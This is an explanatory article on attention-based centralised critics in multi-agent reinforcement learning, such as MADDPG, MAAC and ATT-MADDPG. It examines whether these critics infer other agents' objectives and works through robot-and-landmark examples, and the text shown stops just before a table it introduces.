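# Attention-based centralised critics in multi-agent reinforcement learning and whether they infer other agents' objectives

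## Agents, critics, objectives and beliefs: the background

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, gets a number called a reward after each action, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time in the same environment. The agents might be warehouse robots or players in a video game.

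Researchers often train each agent with a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from the current moment on. In many systems the critic receives the observations and actions of all the agents, including agents with goals of their own. Some authors say that such a critic models the other agents. *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes a method that, through the training of its critic, "implicitly learns a joint belief over other agents' utility functions". A utility function turns several rewards into one score. Whether this description is right depends a good deal on the critic's inputs and on what "belief" means.

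### Two robots and two landmarks

In a simple example, two wheeled robots move around a floor with a red landmark and a blue one. At every time step, each robot picks a direction and a speed. In the team version, both robots earn more reward the closer each landmark is to its nearest robot, and both lose reward when they collide, so the best plan is to take one landmark each. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) uses a task of this kind, called cooperative navigation.

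The usual formal description is a partially observable Markov game. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call it a partially observable stochastic game and build it from these parts:

- a set of agents, numbered 1 to $N$;
- a set of states, where a state $s$ fixes everything about the situation (for the robots: positions, speeds, battery levels);
- a set of actions for each agent, with $a = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$ for the joint action;
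- a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of the next state $s'$ given the current state and the joint action;
- a reward function $R_i(s, a, s')$ for each agent $i$;
- an observation function for each agent, which gives the probability of each observation $o_i$ that the agent might receive;
- a probability distribution over starting states.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and joint action. "Partially observable" means that agent $i$ receives an observation $o_i$ instead of the state $s$. For example, robot 1 might observe robot 2's position but not its remaining charge. Each agent has its own reward function, and the team version is the special case in which these functions are all the same.

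An agent's policy $\pi_i$ gives the probability of each action, given what the agent has observed. The network that computes it is called the actor. Strictly, the policy should depend on the whole history of observations, but many systems, including that of Lowe and colleagues, use only the latest one. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warns that policies without memory can be arbitrarily worse than those with it, though they do fine when earlier observations add little information.

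Each agent tries to maximise its expected return, the discounted sum of its rewards:

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_i^t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. Lowe and colleagues set it to 0.95, so a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts for about 0.6.

### How a critic trains an actor

The critic estimates the action-value function $Q$, where $Q_i(s, a)$ is agent $i$'s expected return if the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$ and then follow their current policies.

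Nobody hands the critic the right answer, so it learns from its own later estimates. After one step the agent has a real reward $r_i$ and finds itself in a new state $s'$, where its policy and those of the others choose new actions $a'$. The temporal-difference target is

$$y = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s', a')$$

and training nudges $Q_i(s, a)$ towards $y$. Suppose the critic put the value of robot 1's move at 5.0. The robot then received a reward of 0.2 and landed in a situation that the critic puts at 6.0. The target is 0.2 + 0.95 × 6.0 = 5.9, so the old estimate was 0.9 too low, and training raises it a little.

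The actor learns from the critic through the policy gradient:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)\; Q_i(s, a) \,\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, and the gradients are with respect to the actor's own parameters. The first factor is the direction in which to change those parameters so that action $a_i$ becomes more likely. The second factor, the critic's value estimate, scales that change, so actions with a high estimated value become more frequent at the expense of the rest. The critic affects behaviour only through this estimate or, in some methods, through its slope.

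### Why other learners cause trouble, and a way round it

In the first case, robot 1 trains with a critic that receives only robot 1's own observation and action. Early in training, robot 2 mostly goes to the blue landmark, so robot 1 learns that driving to red earns a reward. Then robot 2's policy changes and it starts going to red. The same move by robot 1, from the same position, now ends in a collision. From robot 1's point of view, the environment is non-stationary, meaning that the rules that determine the results of its actions change over time.

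A single learner has a mild form of this problem, since its value estimates depend on its own policy, which keeps changing. Albrecht and colleagues call this the moving target problem and point out that it is worse with several learners, because all their policies change at the same time. Many algorithms also store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them again later. If robot 2 used to go to blue but has since switched, the steps stored before the switch give robot 1 misleading training data.

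The common answer is centralised training with decentralised execution. Training usually happens in a simulator, where information from all the agents is available. The critic is needed only during training, so it can receive all of this information. Each actor receives only its own agent's observations, so it can run alone afterwards. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces the idea back through research on planning to the theory of team decisions in the 1950s, and notes that, as far as he knows, nobody has formally defined it. In practice, the term covers any use during training of information that the agents will lack when they act.

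This helps because of a simple fact about the transition function. If the critic receives the actions of both robots, then it no longer matters for predicting the next state which policies produced those actions:

$$P(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2, \pi_1, \pi_2) = P(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$$

Lowe and colleagues give this as a primary motivation for their method. The solution is only partial, because the target $y$ also contains the *next* actions, which come from the current policies. If robot 2's policy changes, the correct value of a joint action changes too. An accurate centralised critic must therefore somehow reflect how the other agents currently behave. This is why much of the talk about critics "modelling" other agents seems plausible.

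### MADDPG, the plain centralised critic

The method of Lowe and colleagues goes by the name MADDPG, for multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient. It is the plainest centralised critic and a useful baseline for everything fancier. Each agent $i$ has its own critic,

$$Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N), \qquad \mathbf{x} = (o_1, \dots, o_N)$$

The critic takes the observations and actions of all the agents as one long vector and outputs one number. The vector can also include further information about the state. If each of the two robots observes its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the two landmarks and the other robot, its observation has ten numbers. With two more for each robot's action, the critic's input has 24 numbers. The architecture doesn't mark which numbers belong to which robot, so the network has to learn that from the data.

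Training goes round a loop:

1. The robots act, with some random noise added so that they explore, and the system stores each step in a replay buffer: all observations, all actions, all rewards, and the observations that followed.
2. For each agent, the system draws a batch of stored steps and computes the target $y$ from that agent's own reward. The next actions in the target come from slowly updated copies of all the actors.
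3. It adjusts the critic to shrink the squared difference between $Q_i$ and $y$.
4. It adjusts the actor. Actions here are continuous and the policy is deterministic, so the system asks the critic in which direction a small change to $a_i$ would raise $Q_i$, with the other agents' actions left as they were, and moves the actor's output that way.

Each MADDPG agent has its own critic, so agents can have different or even opposed rewards. In one test, a "speaker" saw the colour of the target landmark and a "listener" had to move to that landmark using the speaker's messages. MADDPG's listener reached the target 84.0% of the time. Several methods without a centralised critic failed, and their listeners typically ignored the messages and stopped in the middle of the landmarks.

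Step 2 requires the other agents' policies. Lowe and colleagues also tried a version without them, in which each agent trains an extra network to predict another agent's actions from that agent's observations. This network, which had its own training loss, was the explicit model of the other agent's policy, and it was separate from the critic. The speaker's model of the listener was fairly inaccurate, yet the pair succeeded as often as with the true policies. Good team performance did not require an accurate model, so a score is weak evidence about how well agents model each other.

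*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduced COMA, which uses one centralised critic for a team with a shared reward. To judge one agent's action, COMA takes the critic's estimate and subtracts the policy-weighted average estimate over all the actions that agent could have taken, keeping the other agents' actions fixed.

Neither method is widely used any more. According to Amato, the most widely used centralised-critic method is now some form of MAPPO, which combines a centralised critic with an algorithm that limits how far each update can move a policy. The basic arrangement has survived, and many later methods differ mainly in how the critic combines its inputs, for instance by using attention to weight the other agents instead of joining everything into one vector. All of these methods discard the critic after training, so anything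 it represented about the other agents remains only through its effect on the actors.

### Policy, intention and objective

"Modelling another agent" can mean at least three different things, and papers slide between them easily.

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, such as steering left in a particular situation. Its intention is the goal it is pursuing in the current episode, such as reaching the red landmark. Its objective is what earns it reward, written as a reward function or as weights on several rewards. The objective can stay the same while the intention changes from one episode to the next. In cooperative navigation, all the agents share one known objective, and they have to work out which agent is going to which landmark. Lowe and colleagues' statement that their agents "learn to infer the landmark they must cover" is therefore at most a claim about intentions.

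Behaviour is weak evidence about objectives, because different objectives often produce the same behaviour. In this example, which sets the team version aside, robot 2 has two separate rewards. It earns points for the landmark it ends up at, 10 for red and 6 for blue, and it loses one point of energy for every metre it drives. A preference vector, a set of weights that sum to 1, sets how much each reward counts. An *eager* robot puts a weight of 0.9 on landmark points and 0.1 on energy, while a *frugal* one puts 0.2 on landmark points and 0.8 on energy.

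| Layout | Objective | Score for red | Score for blue | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 2 m away, blue 5 m away | eager | 8.8 | 4.9 | red |
| Red 2 m away, blue 5 m away | frugal | 0.4 | −2.8 | red |
| Red 8 m away, blue 1 m away | eager | 8.2 | 5.3 | red |
| Red 8 m away, blue 1 m away | frugal | −4.4 | 0.4 | blue |

Staying put scores 0. In the near-red layout both robots drive to red, as would any robot that puts a weight above one sixth on landmark points. An onlooker could predict robot 2's policy perfectly there, and name its intention every time, without learning whether it is eager or frugal. The far-red layout would show which it is. So a network can predict another agent's actions well without identifying that agent's objective. Testing whether it has identified the objective requires situations in which the candidate objectives lead to different choices.

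Agents can also learn to create this ambiguity because it increases their reward. In physical deception, another of Lowe and colleagues' tasks, a team knows which landmark is the target and an adversary does not. The team is rewarded when one of its members is close to the target and penalised when the adversary is. With two landmarks, the MADDPG team learned to cover both about 94% of the time, so an observer could infer very little from its movements about which was the target.

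### Types, priors and beliefs

Game theorists say that players have incomplete information when they do not know one another's objectives. The standard treatment goes back to John Harsanyi in 1967. Textbook games usually assume that every player knows every reward function. But in multi-agent reinforcement learning, as Albrecht and colleagues note, agents typically do not know the others' reward functions, or even their own in advance, and only experience the rewards.

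A player's type is everything that the player knows and the others do not. Robot 2's type could be its preference vector, perhaps together with its battery level. The prior is the probability distribution over types before anyone has seen any evidence, for example a 50% chance of eager and a 50% chance of frugal. A belief is a probability distribution over something unobserved, updated by evidence.

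The update follows Bayes' rule. Suppose robot 2 is a bit erratic: in the far-red layout an eager robot sets off towards red nine times in ten, and a frugal one twice in ten. Robot 1 starts from the even prior and sees robot 2 set off towards red. The probability that robot 2 is eager rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.82$$

In the near-red layout, if both types set off towards red equally often, the same observation leaves the probability at 0.5.

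Computing a belief exactly is infeasible in a realistic environment. Albrecht and colleagues explain that, even with a single agent and a hidden state, the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables that make up the state. With several agents, an agent must also reason about what the others observed and did, which requires knowing their policies and observation functions. Deep learning systems usually use a recurrent network instead, which reads observations one at a time and carries forward a vector summarising them. That vector may come to hold much of the information a belief would. It is reasonable to call this an implicit belief if the information affects the network's outputs or can be decoded from the vector, even though the network was not trained to state it. But this has to be tested, because a vector can affect the output without representing a probability distribution.

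A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each player does as well as it can on average over the others' types, knowing only its own. If $\sigma_i$ tells player $i$ what to do for each type $\theta_i$ it might have, and $U_i$ is its expected return, the condition for every player and every type is

$$\sigma_i(\theta_i) \in \arg\max_{\pi_i}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i}}\left[\, U_i(\pi_i, \sigma_{-i}(\theta_{-i}); \theta_i, \theta_{-i}) \mid \theta_i \,\right]$$

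where $-i$ stands for all the other players.

For example, suppose that in the far-red layout robot 1 earns 1 point if the robots end up at different landmarks and nothing otherwise. Robot 2's rewards are those in the table and do not depend on robot 1. The robots commit to their landmarks at the same time, robot 2 no longer makes mistakes, and the prior probability that it is eager is 0.7. Robot 2 does best by choosing red if it is eager and blue if it is frugal. Robot 1's best reply is blue, which earns 0.7 on average, against 0.3 for red. Neither robot can gain by changing its strategy, so this is an equilibrium, and robot 1 reached its part of it without finding out robot 2's type. This kind of equilibrium requires a prior over types and a correct view of what each type does, but it does not require anyone to observe or infer the actual type. Knowing the type would still help robot 1,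 because it would then earn the full point every time.

### Given, readable and hidden objectives

To assess a claim that a critic has learned about another agent's objective, we need to know how information about that objective could have reached the critic. This can happen in three ways, and the theoretical part of Li and colleagues' paper includes a case for each.

The objective may be *given* to the critic as an input. The designer appends robot 2's preference vector, (0.9, 0.1) or (0.2, 0.8), to the inputs of robot 1's critic. Li and colleagues treat this as the case in which agents observe one another's preferences. The critic still has to learn what an eager robot tends to do and how that affects robot 1's return, but it does not need to infer whether robot 2 is eager.

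An agent's preference may be *readable*, meaning that it is a function of some observation the critic receives. Li and colleagues write this as $w_i = g(o_i)$, where $w_i$ is agent $i$'s preference vector. Their example is a train passenger who cares about punctuality when time is tight and about price when booking well ahead. Suppose robot 2's preference depends on its battery, so that it is frugal below 20% charge and eager above. Robot 1 cannot observe robot 2's battery, but the centralised critic can, because its input includes robot 2's whole observation. The critic needs to learn a rule about battery levels, much as it learns a rule about distances, and it could apply that rule to a robot that had not yet moved.

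An agent's objective may also be *hidden*, meaning that it appears in none of the network's inputs, either directly or in another form, and can only be inferred from behaviour. For example, robot 2's owner sets a new preference vector before each episode, and only robot 2's own actor receives it. In Li and colleagues' version, the only information each agent is given about the others' preferences is that they come from a uniform distribution. The hidden case is the only one in which "inferring another agent's objective" has its ordinary meaning.

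Robot 2's objective is hidden if two episodes could begin with exactly the same critic inputs, before any agent has acted, and still differ in that objective. Otherwise, the objective is given or readable, and a correct response from the critic shows only that it can use its inputs.

Whether another agent's objective has to be inferred can differ between an agent's actor and its critic. In Lowe and colleagues' keep-away task, a team knows the target landmark, and adversaries that do not know it try to push the team away. Lowe and colleagues write that the adversaries must infer the target from the team's movements. This is true of the adversaries' actors, but an adversary's critic receives the target directly if its input includes every agent's observations. Similarly, in the speaker-listener task, the listener's actor depends on the speaker's messages, while its critic can get the colour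 from the speaker's observation. Centralised training generally gives critics direct access to objectives that are hidden from the actors. An experiment can therefore look like a test of inference because the actors lack the information, even though the critic receives it as input.

Even a truly hidden objective leaves nothing to infer if it never varies. If robot 2 is frugal in every training episode, its frugality is a fixed feature of the environment, like the friction of the floor, and the critic's estimates will account for it. The critic has to infer the objective only when it varies between episodes, and a basic MADDPG critic has little evidence to infer it from. It receives robot 2's position, speed and chosen action for a single time step. That may be enough in the far-red layout, but in the near-red layout even a longer record of robot 2 driving to a nearby red landmark would not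 help.

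## How an attention-based critic is built and trained

Each of MADDPG's $N$ critics takes in the observations and actions of all $N$ agents, so the total input grows with the square of the number of agents. Much of a critic's input may be irrelevant to its agent. Iqbal and Sha (2019), in *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a soccer defender, who has to watch the player with the ball and any nearby attackers but can usually ignore the opposing goalkeeper. The attackers the defender needs to watch change during the game.

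The Multi-Actor-Attention-Critic (MAAC) replaces the long joined vector with a weighted sum over the other agents, whose weights the critic recomputes at every time step. Many later attention-based critics are variations on MAAC.

### From observations to a value estimate

This section describes the version for discrete actions, where an agent picks from a short list such as up, down, left, right and stay. The critic estimates agent $i$'s return in five steps.

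1. A one-layer network turns each other agent's observation and action into an agent embedding, $e_j = g_j(o_j, a_j)$. For agent $i$ itself, a similar network uses only the observation, so $e_i = g_i(o_i)$.
2. A learned matrix $W_q$ turns $e_i$ into a vector called the query. A second matrix $W_k$ turns every other agent's embedding into a key. The dot product of the query with a key gives a score for how well the two match.
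3. The critic divides the scores by the square root of the key's length $d$, which keeps them in a range where training works well. A softmax then turns them into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \neq i} \exp(s_{im})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{(W_k e_j)^\top (W_q e_i)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

4. A third matrix $V$ turns each other agent's embedding into the vector that the critic will actually add up. Confusingly, this vector is known as the "value", though it has nothing to do with expected reward. The critic sums these vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight:

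$$x_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij}\, h(V e_j)$$

The function $h$ leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones.

5. A two-layer network $f_i$ takes $e_i$ and $x_i$ and outputs an estimated return for every action that agent $i$ could take.

MAAC runs four parallel copies of steps 2 to 4, called heads. Each head has its own matrices, so one can give the most weight to one agent while another gives the most weight to a different agent. The critic joins the four outputs end to end before step 5.

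All the agents share the matrices $W_q$, $W_k$ and $V$, while each has its own $g$ and $f$. Sharing the matrices encourages the embeddings of different agents to use a common format. The length of the summary $x_i$ doesn't depend on the number of agents. However, the attention weights always sum to 1, even when no other agent affects agent $i$'s reward.

Like MADDPG's critic, this one receives only the current time step, and it has no separate input for what another agent is rewarded for.

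### One forward pass by hand

Suppose three robots share a floor with a red and a blue landmark, and the critic is estimating robot 1's return. Real embeddings in MAAC have 128 numbers with no obvious meanings, but in this example each robot's embedding has only two. The first is high if the robot is close to the red landmark or driving towards it, and the second is high if the robot is close to the blue landmark or driving towards it.

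Robot 1 is near red, so $e_1 = (1, 0)$. Robot 2 is driving fast towards red and will pass fairly close to blue, so $e_2 = (2, 1)$. Robot 3 is about to reach blue, so $e_3 = (0, 3)$. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses one head, and the three matrices leave every vector unchanged.

| Step | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product with robot 1's query (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Divided by √2 | 1.41 | 0 |
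| Exponential | 4.11 | 1 |
| Attention weight | 4.11 / 5.11 ≈ 0.8 | 1 / 5.11 ≈ 0.2 |

The weighted sum is

$$x_1 = 0.8 \times (2, 1) + 0.2 \times (0, 3) = (1.6,\ 1.4)$$

For this example, a simple formula can replace the output network. The return from heading to a landmark is 5, plus robot 1's own number for that landmark, minus twice the landmark's number in $x_1$. The subtraction accounts for collisions with other robots there. The return is therefore 5 + 1 − 3.2 = 2.8 for red and 5 + 0 − 2.8 = 2.2 for blue.

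If the critic had given each robot a weight of 0.5, the sum would have been (1, 2), and the estimates would have been 4.0 for red and 1.0 for blue. The learned weights make red look much less attractive because robot 2, which is also going there, has a larger weight.

Robot 2 got the larger weight here because its embedding resembled robot 1's. Training can also produce weights that depend on something other than resemblance, since it adjusts the matrices in whatever way makes the return estimates more accurate. No step of the calculation predicted robot 2's next action or estimated what earns it reward.

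### Training the critics and the actors

Because the agents share parameters, MAAC trains all the critics together, with a loss that adds up their squared errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q_i(o, a) - y_i\right)^2\right]$$

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\, Q_i(o', a') - \lambda \log \pi_i(a'_i \mid o'_i) \,\right]$$

Each target $y_i$ contains only agent $i$'s own reward. The term with $\lambda$ comes from soft actor-critic, which gives agents a small bonus for keeping their actions somewhat random so that they keep exploring. Iqbal and Sha set $\lambda$ to 0.01. As in MADDPG, the next actions $a'$ come from slowly updated copies of all the actors, so the targets gradually reflect changes in the other agents' behaviour.

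Iqbal and Sha justify sharing parameters between opponents by arguing that estimating several agents' returns amounts to several related prediction problems, which can use common features even when the rewards conflict. Because of this sharing, when the critic for robot 2 makes an error, the correction also changes the matrices that robot 1's critic uses. Robot 2's rewards can thus influence robot 1's critic during training, although they are never among its inputs. This could help the critic encode a fixed objective. If the objective changed every episode, the shared matrices could at best encode its average or a rule for inferring it from the inputs.

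To train an actor, MAAC borrows COMA's comparison of each action with the agent's average action:

$$A_i(o, a) = Q_i(o, a) - \sum_{a'_i} \pi_i(a'_i \mid o_i)\, Q_i(o, (a'_i, a_{-i}))$$

The sum is the baseline, computed with the other agents' actions $a_{-i}$ held fixed. In the example, suppose robot 1's policy picks red with probability 0.75 and blue with probability 0.25. The baseline is 0.75 × 2.8 + 0.25 × 2.2 = 2.65. Red gets an advantage of +0.15 and blue gets −0.45, so training makes red more likely. If an action by robot 2 raised both estimates by 3, the advantages would not change, and robot 1 would get no credit for its neighbour's move.

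MAAC's version, unlike COMA's, works for agents with separate rewards and for agents with different sets of actions. It also takes little computation, because the output network produces the estimates for all of an agent's actions at once. This is why the agent's embedding in step 1 must exclude its own action.

When MAAC updates the actors, it samples new actions for all agents from their current policies. MADDPG instead takes the other agents' actions from the replay buffer, where they may be out of date. Iqbal and Sha point out that using these old actions can cause agents to fail to coordinate based on their current policies.

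The experiments ran 12 copies of the environment in parallel, with episodes of 100 steps. After every 100 steps, the system updated the critics and actors four times, each time on 1,024 stored time steps.

### Three games with different results

Iqbal and Sha tested MAAC on three games, all in a simple two-dimensional simulator.

In Cooperative Treasure Collection, six hunters pick up coloured treasure and bring it to one of two banks, each of which accepts one colour. All the agents share the reward for a delivery. The hunters also share a reward for each pick-up and receive a penalty for bumping into one another. Every agent can see where the others are. In Farama's *Collect Treasure*, a closely matching game in a current open-source package, each agent also observes the colour of the treasure each hunter is carrying. That colour largely reveals where a loaded hunter intends to go, because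 it determines which bank the hunter should visit.

Rover-Tower has four rovers and four towers, paired at random at the start of each episode. Each rover has to reach a destination but cannot see its surroundings. Its tower cannot move, but it can locate the rover and the destination, and it sends the rover one of five possible messages at each step. The rover and tower share a penalty based on the rover's distance from its destination. The other three pairs' actions do not affect their reward.

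The third game was cooperative navigation, taken over from the MADDPG experiments.

For a fair comparison, Iqbal and Sha gave all the methods roughly the same total number of parameters and trained each with six random seeds. They also built versions of MADDPG and COMA that use soft actor-critic, called MADDPG+SAC and COMA+SAC. The DDPG baseline trains each agent alone, with a critic that receives only that agent's information. They also tested a version of MAAC with uniform attention, which fixes every weight at $1/(N-1)$ and leaves the rest of the method unchanged.

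| Method | Treasure Collection | Rover-Tower | Cooperative navigation (average reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAAC | good | good | −1.74 ± 0.05 |
| MAAC, uniform attention | good | poor | −1.76 ± 0.05 |
| MADDPG+SAC | poor | good | −2.09 ± 0.12 |
| COMA+SAC | poor | poor | −1.89 ± 0.07 |
| DDPG | surprisingly good | fails | not reported |

Learned weights made a clear difference only in Rover-Tower. Iqbal and Sha argue that in the other two games the agents share most rewards and each agent's own observation is enough for a decent prediction, so the critic does not need to give any one agent more weight. Consistent with this, DDPG did well in Treasure Collection without any information from the other agents. In Rover-Tower, a rover's return depends on what one particular tower observes, and an equal average over seven other agents mixes that information with much that is irrelevant.

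MAAC's advantage over MADDPG+SAC in Treasure Collection grew with the number of agents, from 17% with 4 agents to 98% with 8 and 208% with 12, after adjusting for the range of rewards in each version. Iqbal and Sha attribute this to MAAC's ability to select which agents to attend to and compress their information into a fixed-size vector. Compression is the more convincing part of this explanation, since uniform attention did about as well as learned attention in the 8-agent game. MAAC's critics also share parameters and MADDPG+SAC's do not, which could account for some of the gap.

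The case for selection is stronger in Rover-Tower, where MADDPG did well with 8 agents but got worse as Iqbal and Sha added more, while MAAC's performance held up.

### The rover and its tower

Iqbal and Sha also plotted the critic's attention weights for one of the rovers. The weights on the other rovers were always close to zero. Among the towers, the critic put most of the weight on the one paired with that rover, and when the pairing changed, the weight moved to the new partner. The critic learned to favour the correct tower without any labels identifying it, because doing so improved its estimates.

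This is the paper's best evidence that the weights can track something meaningful. Whether it involves inference depends on how the critic could identify the right tower. The pairing changes between episodes and the critic has no record of earlier steps, so it can identify the right tower only if the current step's observations and actions contain the pairing in some form.

Iqbal and Sha do not list what the observations contain, so it is uncertain whether they include an explicit label for the pairing. But the towers' actors, which also have no memory, learned to send useful messages. To do that, a tower must be able to tell from its current observation which rover is its own, or at least where that rover is and where it has to go. The critic receives the same observation.

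The message is a less likely clue to which tower is paired with the rover. The rover receives its paired tower's message as part of its observation, as *Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (2025) also describes for this game. But with four towers and only five possible messages, two towers will often send the same one, so matching the message in the rover's observation to a tower's message would not reliably identify the partner.

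A tower's objective is to bring one particular rover to its destination, and the tower-rover pairing changes from episode to episode. The critic can therefore very probably read the objective from the observations. The plot shows that the critic learned to use this information to decide whose observation matters for the rover's return. To test whether the critic can infer objectives from behaviour, an experiment would have to remove the pairing from the observations and give the critic a record of several steps.

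Iqbal and Sha also plotted how concentrated the attention weights became during training. They measured this by entropy, which is 0 when a head puts all its weight on one agent and highest when it weights all agents equally. In Rover-Tower, each rover's critic came to rely on a different combination of the four heads, while in Treasure Collection all the agents used the heads in much the same way. Iqbal and Sha connect this difference to the rewards, which are separate for each pair in Rover-Tower and mostly shared in Treasure Collection.

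### Later designs

Researchers have since adapted attention-based critics to many tasks, mostly to get higher scores or faster learning. Several of these designs directly give the network information about the other agents' objectives.

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic with Hierarchical Graph Attention Network* (Ryu, Shin and Park, 2020) introduces HAMA, a method in which the agents are sorted into groups, such as predators and prey, before training begins. HAMA has two levels of attention. The first weighs the agents within each group and produces one summary per group, and the second weighs the summaries. Both the actors and the critics use this structure. In a predator-prey game, an agent's group determines whether it earns reward by catching or by escaping, so the grouping gives the network each agent's broad objective.

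Ryu and colleagues tested the parts separately in a game with three predators and three prey. They measured how well different predators scored against prey trained with the full method:

| Predators' network | Score |
|---|---|
| No groups, attention over agents (similar to MAAC) | 0.07 |
| Groups, no attention | 0.57 |
| Groups, attention over groups only | 0.37 |
| Groups, attention over agents only | 1.03 |
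| Groups, both kinds of attention | 1.19 |

Attention over agents nearly doubled the grouped network's score, but attention over groups alone lowered it. The largest relative gain came from switching from MAAC to the grouped network, even without attention. It is less clear how much of this gain is due to the grouping, because MAAC also uses a different learning algorithm and has no attention in its actors.

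HAMA's policies could also run with more agents than they were trained with. After training on cooperative navigation with 3 agents, they covered 90% of the landmarks with 50 agents and 96% with 100. For these tests, Ryu and colleagues made the agents much smaller so that they would fit.

*SACHA* (Lin and Ma, 2023) applies attention to path finding, where many robots must reach their own goals on a grid without colliding. Its critic covers only an agent and its two nearest neighbours within view, so the same network can work with any number of robots. For each of these agents, the input includes a map of the distance from every nearby cell to that agent's goal. The input therefore shows both the actor and the critic where the neighbours are trying to go. SACHA had higher success rates and found better paths than earlier learning-based methods in almost all of Lin and Ma's tests.

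In a cellular network, neighbouring base stations have to share out the phones they serve. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-agent Attention Actor-Critic Algorithm for Load Balancing in Cellular Networks*, trained seven simulated base stations with an attention-based critic and reported gains of up to 45% over other multi-agent methods. Their method also trains against an artificial opponent that chooses worst-case conditions, so the 45% figure reflects the combined effect of the critic and this adversarial training.

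Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies*, use attention in the actors as well as the critic. In their Team-Attention-Actor-Critic (TAAC), every agent's policy depends on the whole team's observations, even after training, so the method gives up decentralised execution. An additional loss discourages the agents' attention outputs from becoming too similar, to encourage the agents to take on different roles. Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora compare the attention in the actor to letting agents "put themselves into the shoes" of their colleagues and gain insight into what those colleagues will choose.

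Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora tested TAAC in simulated three-a-side soccer. It came first in a league of 5,000 games, closely followed by PPO, a standard algorithm used here without sharing information between players. MAAC did badly, but the comparison was unfair because it missed the last two stages of training, in which teams played against past versions of themselves. The researchers left it out of those stages because it had learned slowly in the first two, and they acknowledge that too little training or poor settings may explain its result. They did not test TAAC without attention, so its narrow lead over PPO could come from the shared observations or the additional loss instead. They also did not test whether its agents could predict one another's choices.

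Attention-based critics are still in use in 2026. In *A-MADiff* (2026), scheduling agents distribute generative AI tasks over a mobile network. The critic encodes each agent's observation, applies multi-head attention, and adds a label for the agent it is evaluating. It then outputs a value for each possible action, much as MAAC does. Critics that take one long input vector, such as MADDPG's, can also learn to give some parts of the input more influence than others, and MADDPG did well in the 8-agent version of Rover-Tower, where only one other agent matters. *A-MADiff* therefore overstates the case for attention when it says that such critics treat every agent's contribution equally.

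An attention-based critic is not always worth using. *MDGAM-Based Cooperative Task Scheduling for Communication-Constrained Distributed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains baselines with a centralised critic that uses graph attention, a form of attention that follows the links between tasks and agents. The method it proposes has no critic, because of limitations in actor-critic training for its scheduling problem.

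Some recent papers report results with attention removed. In *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology* (2026), agents must reach several targets without colliding. Without the graph-attention critic, they learned much more slowly and did not reach high rewards in the same training time. This shows that the module as a whole was useful, but it does not separate the effect of the learned attention weights from that of the rest of the graph network. A test with uniform weights would do so.

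*Relational Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in High-Speed Railway Markets* (2026) tests the effect of replacing learned attention weights with uniform ones, although it uses attention to combine information about train services into each agent's observation, not to weigh agents in a critic. Uniform weights slowed learning, but a multi-layer graph network in the same model helped compensate for the loss of learned weights. The learned weights were highest for the services that the agent itself operated.

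The most thorough of these comparisons is in *Learning to Contest* (2026), where attention is part of the policy and combines information about how the other agents have been behaving. The paper compares attention with a plain average, an average of learned embeddings, and a recurrent network that reads the agents one after another. A new selfish agent was trained against each version to test how well the policy withstood it, with lower scores being better. Both averages did worse than attention. The recurrent network performed comparably to attention, and did better when competition between the agents was mild. Under the fiercest competition, attention scored 1.16 ± 0.20 and the recurrent network 1.99 ± 1.50, so attention was more stable. The paper attributes the overall result to behavioural information and a flexible way of combining it, "not attention per se".

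## Whether attention weights describe other agents' policies

Test scores can show that attention helps a critic, but not what its weights mean. In MAAC, a weight of 0.8 on robot 2 means that robot 2 gets 80% of the total weight when the critic sums information about the other robots. A policy assigns probabilities to actions, not robots, so MAAC's weights don't have the right form to describe one.

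Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling the Dynamic Joint Policy of Teammates with Attention Multi-agent DDPG*, designed a critic whose weights do have that form. Their method, ATT-MADDPG, adds attention to MADDPG's critic to "explicitly model the dynamic joint policy of teammates". ATT-MADDPG is the best case for reading attention weights as a description of policies, because its design starts from an equation that contains those policies. All agents share one reward, so the teammates have no separate objectives for the critic to infer.

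### An average over what the teammates might do

Suppose agent $i$ is about to take action $a_i$. It knows its teammates' policies but not the actions they are about to take. Its expected return is an average over their possible joint actions $a_{-i}$, each weighted by its probability:

$$Q_i(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\; Q_i(s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

In this example, two robots can each go to the red or the blue landmark. The second and third columns of this table give robot 1's return for each combination of choices, and the last two give its average return under two policies robot 2 might have.

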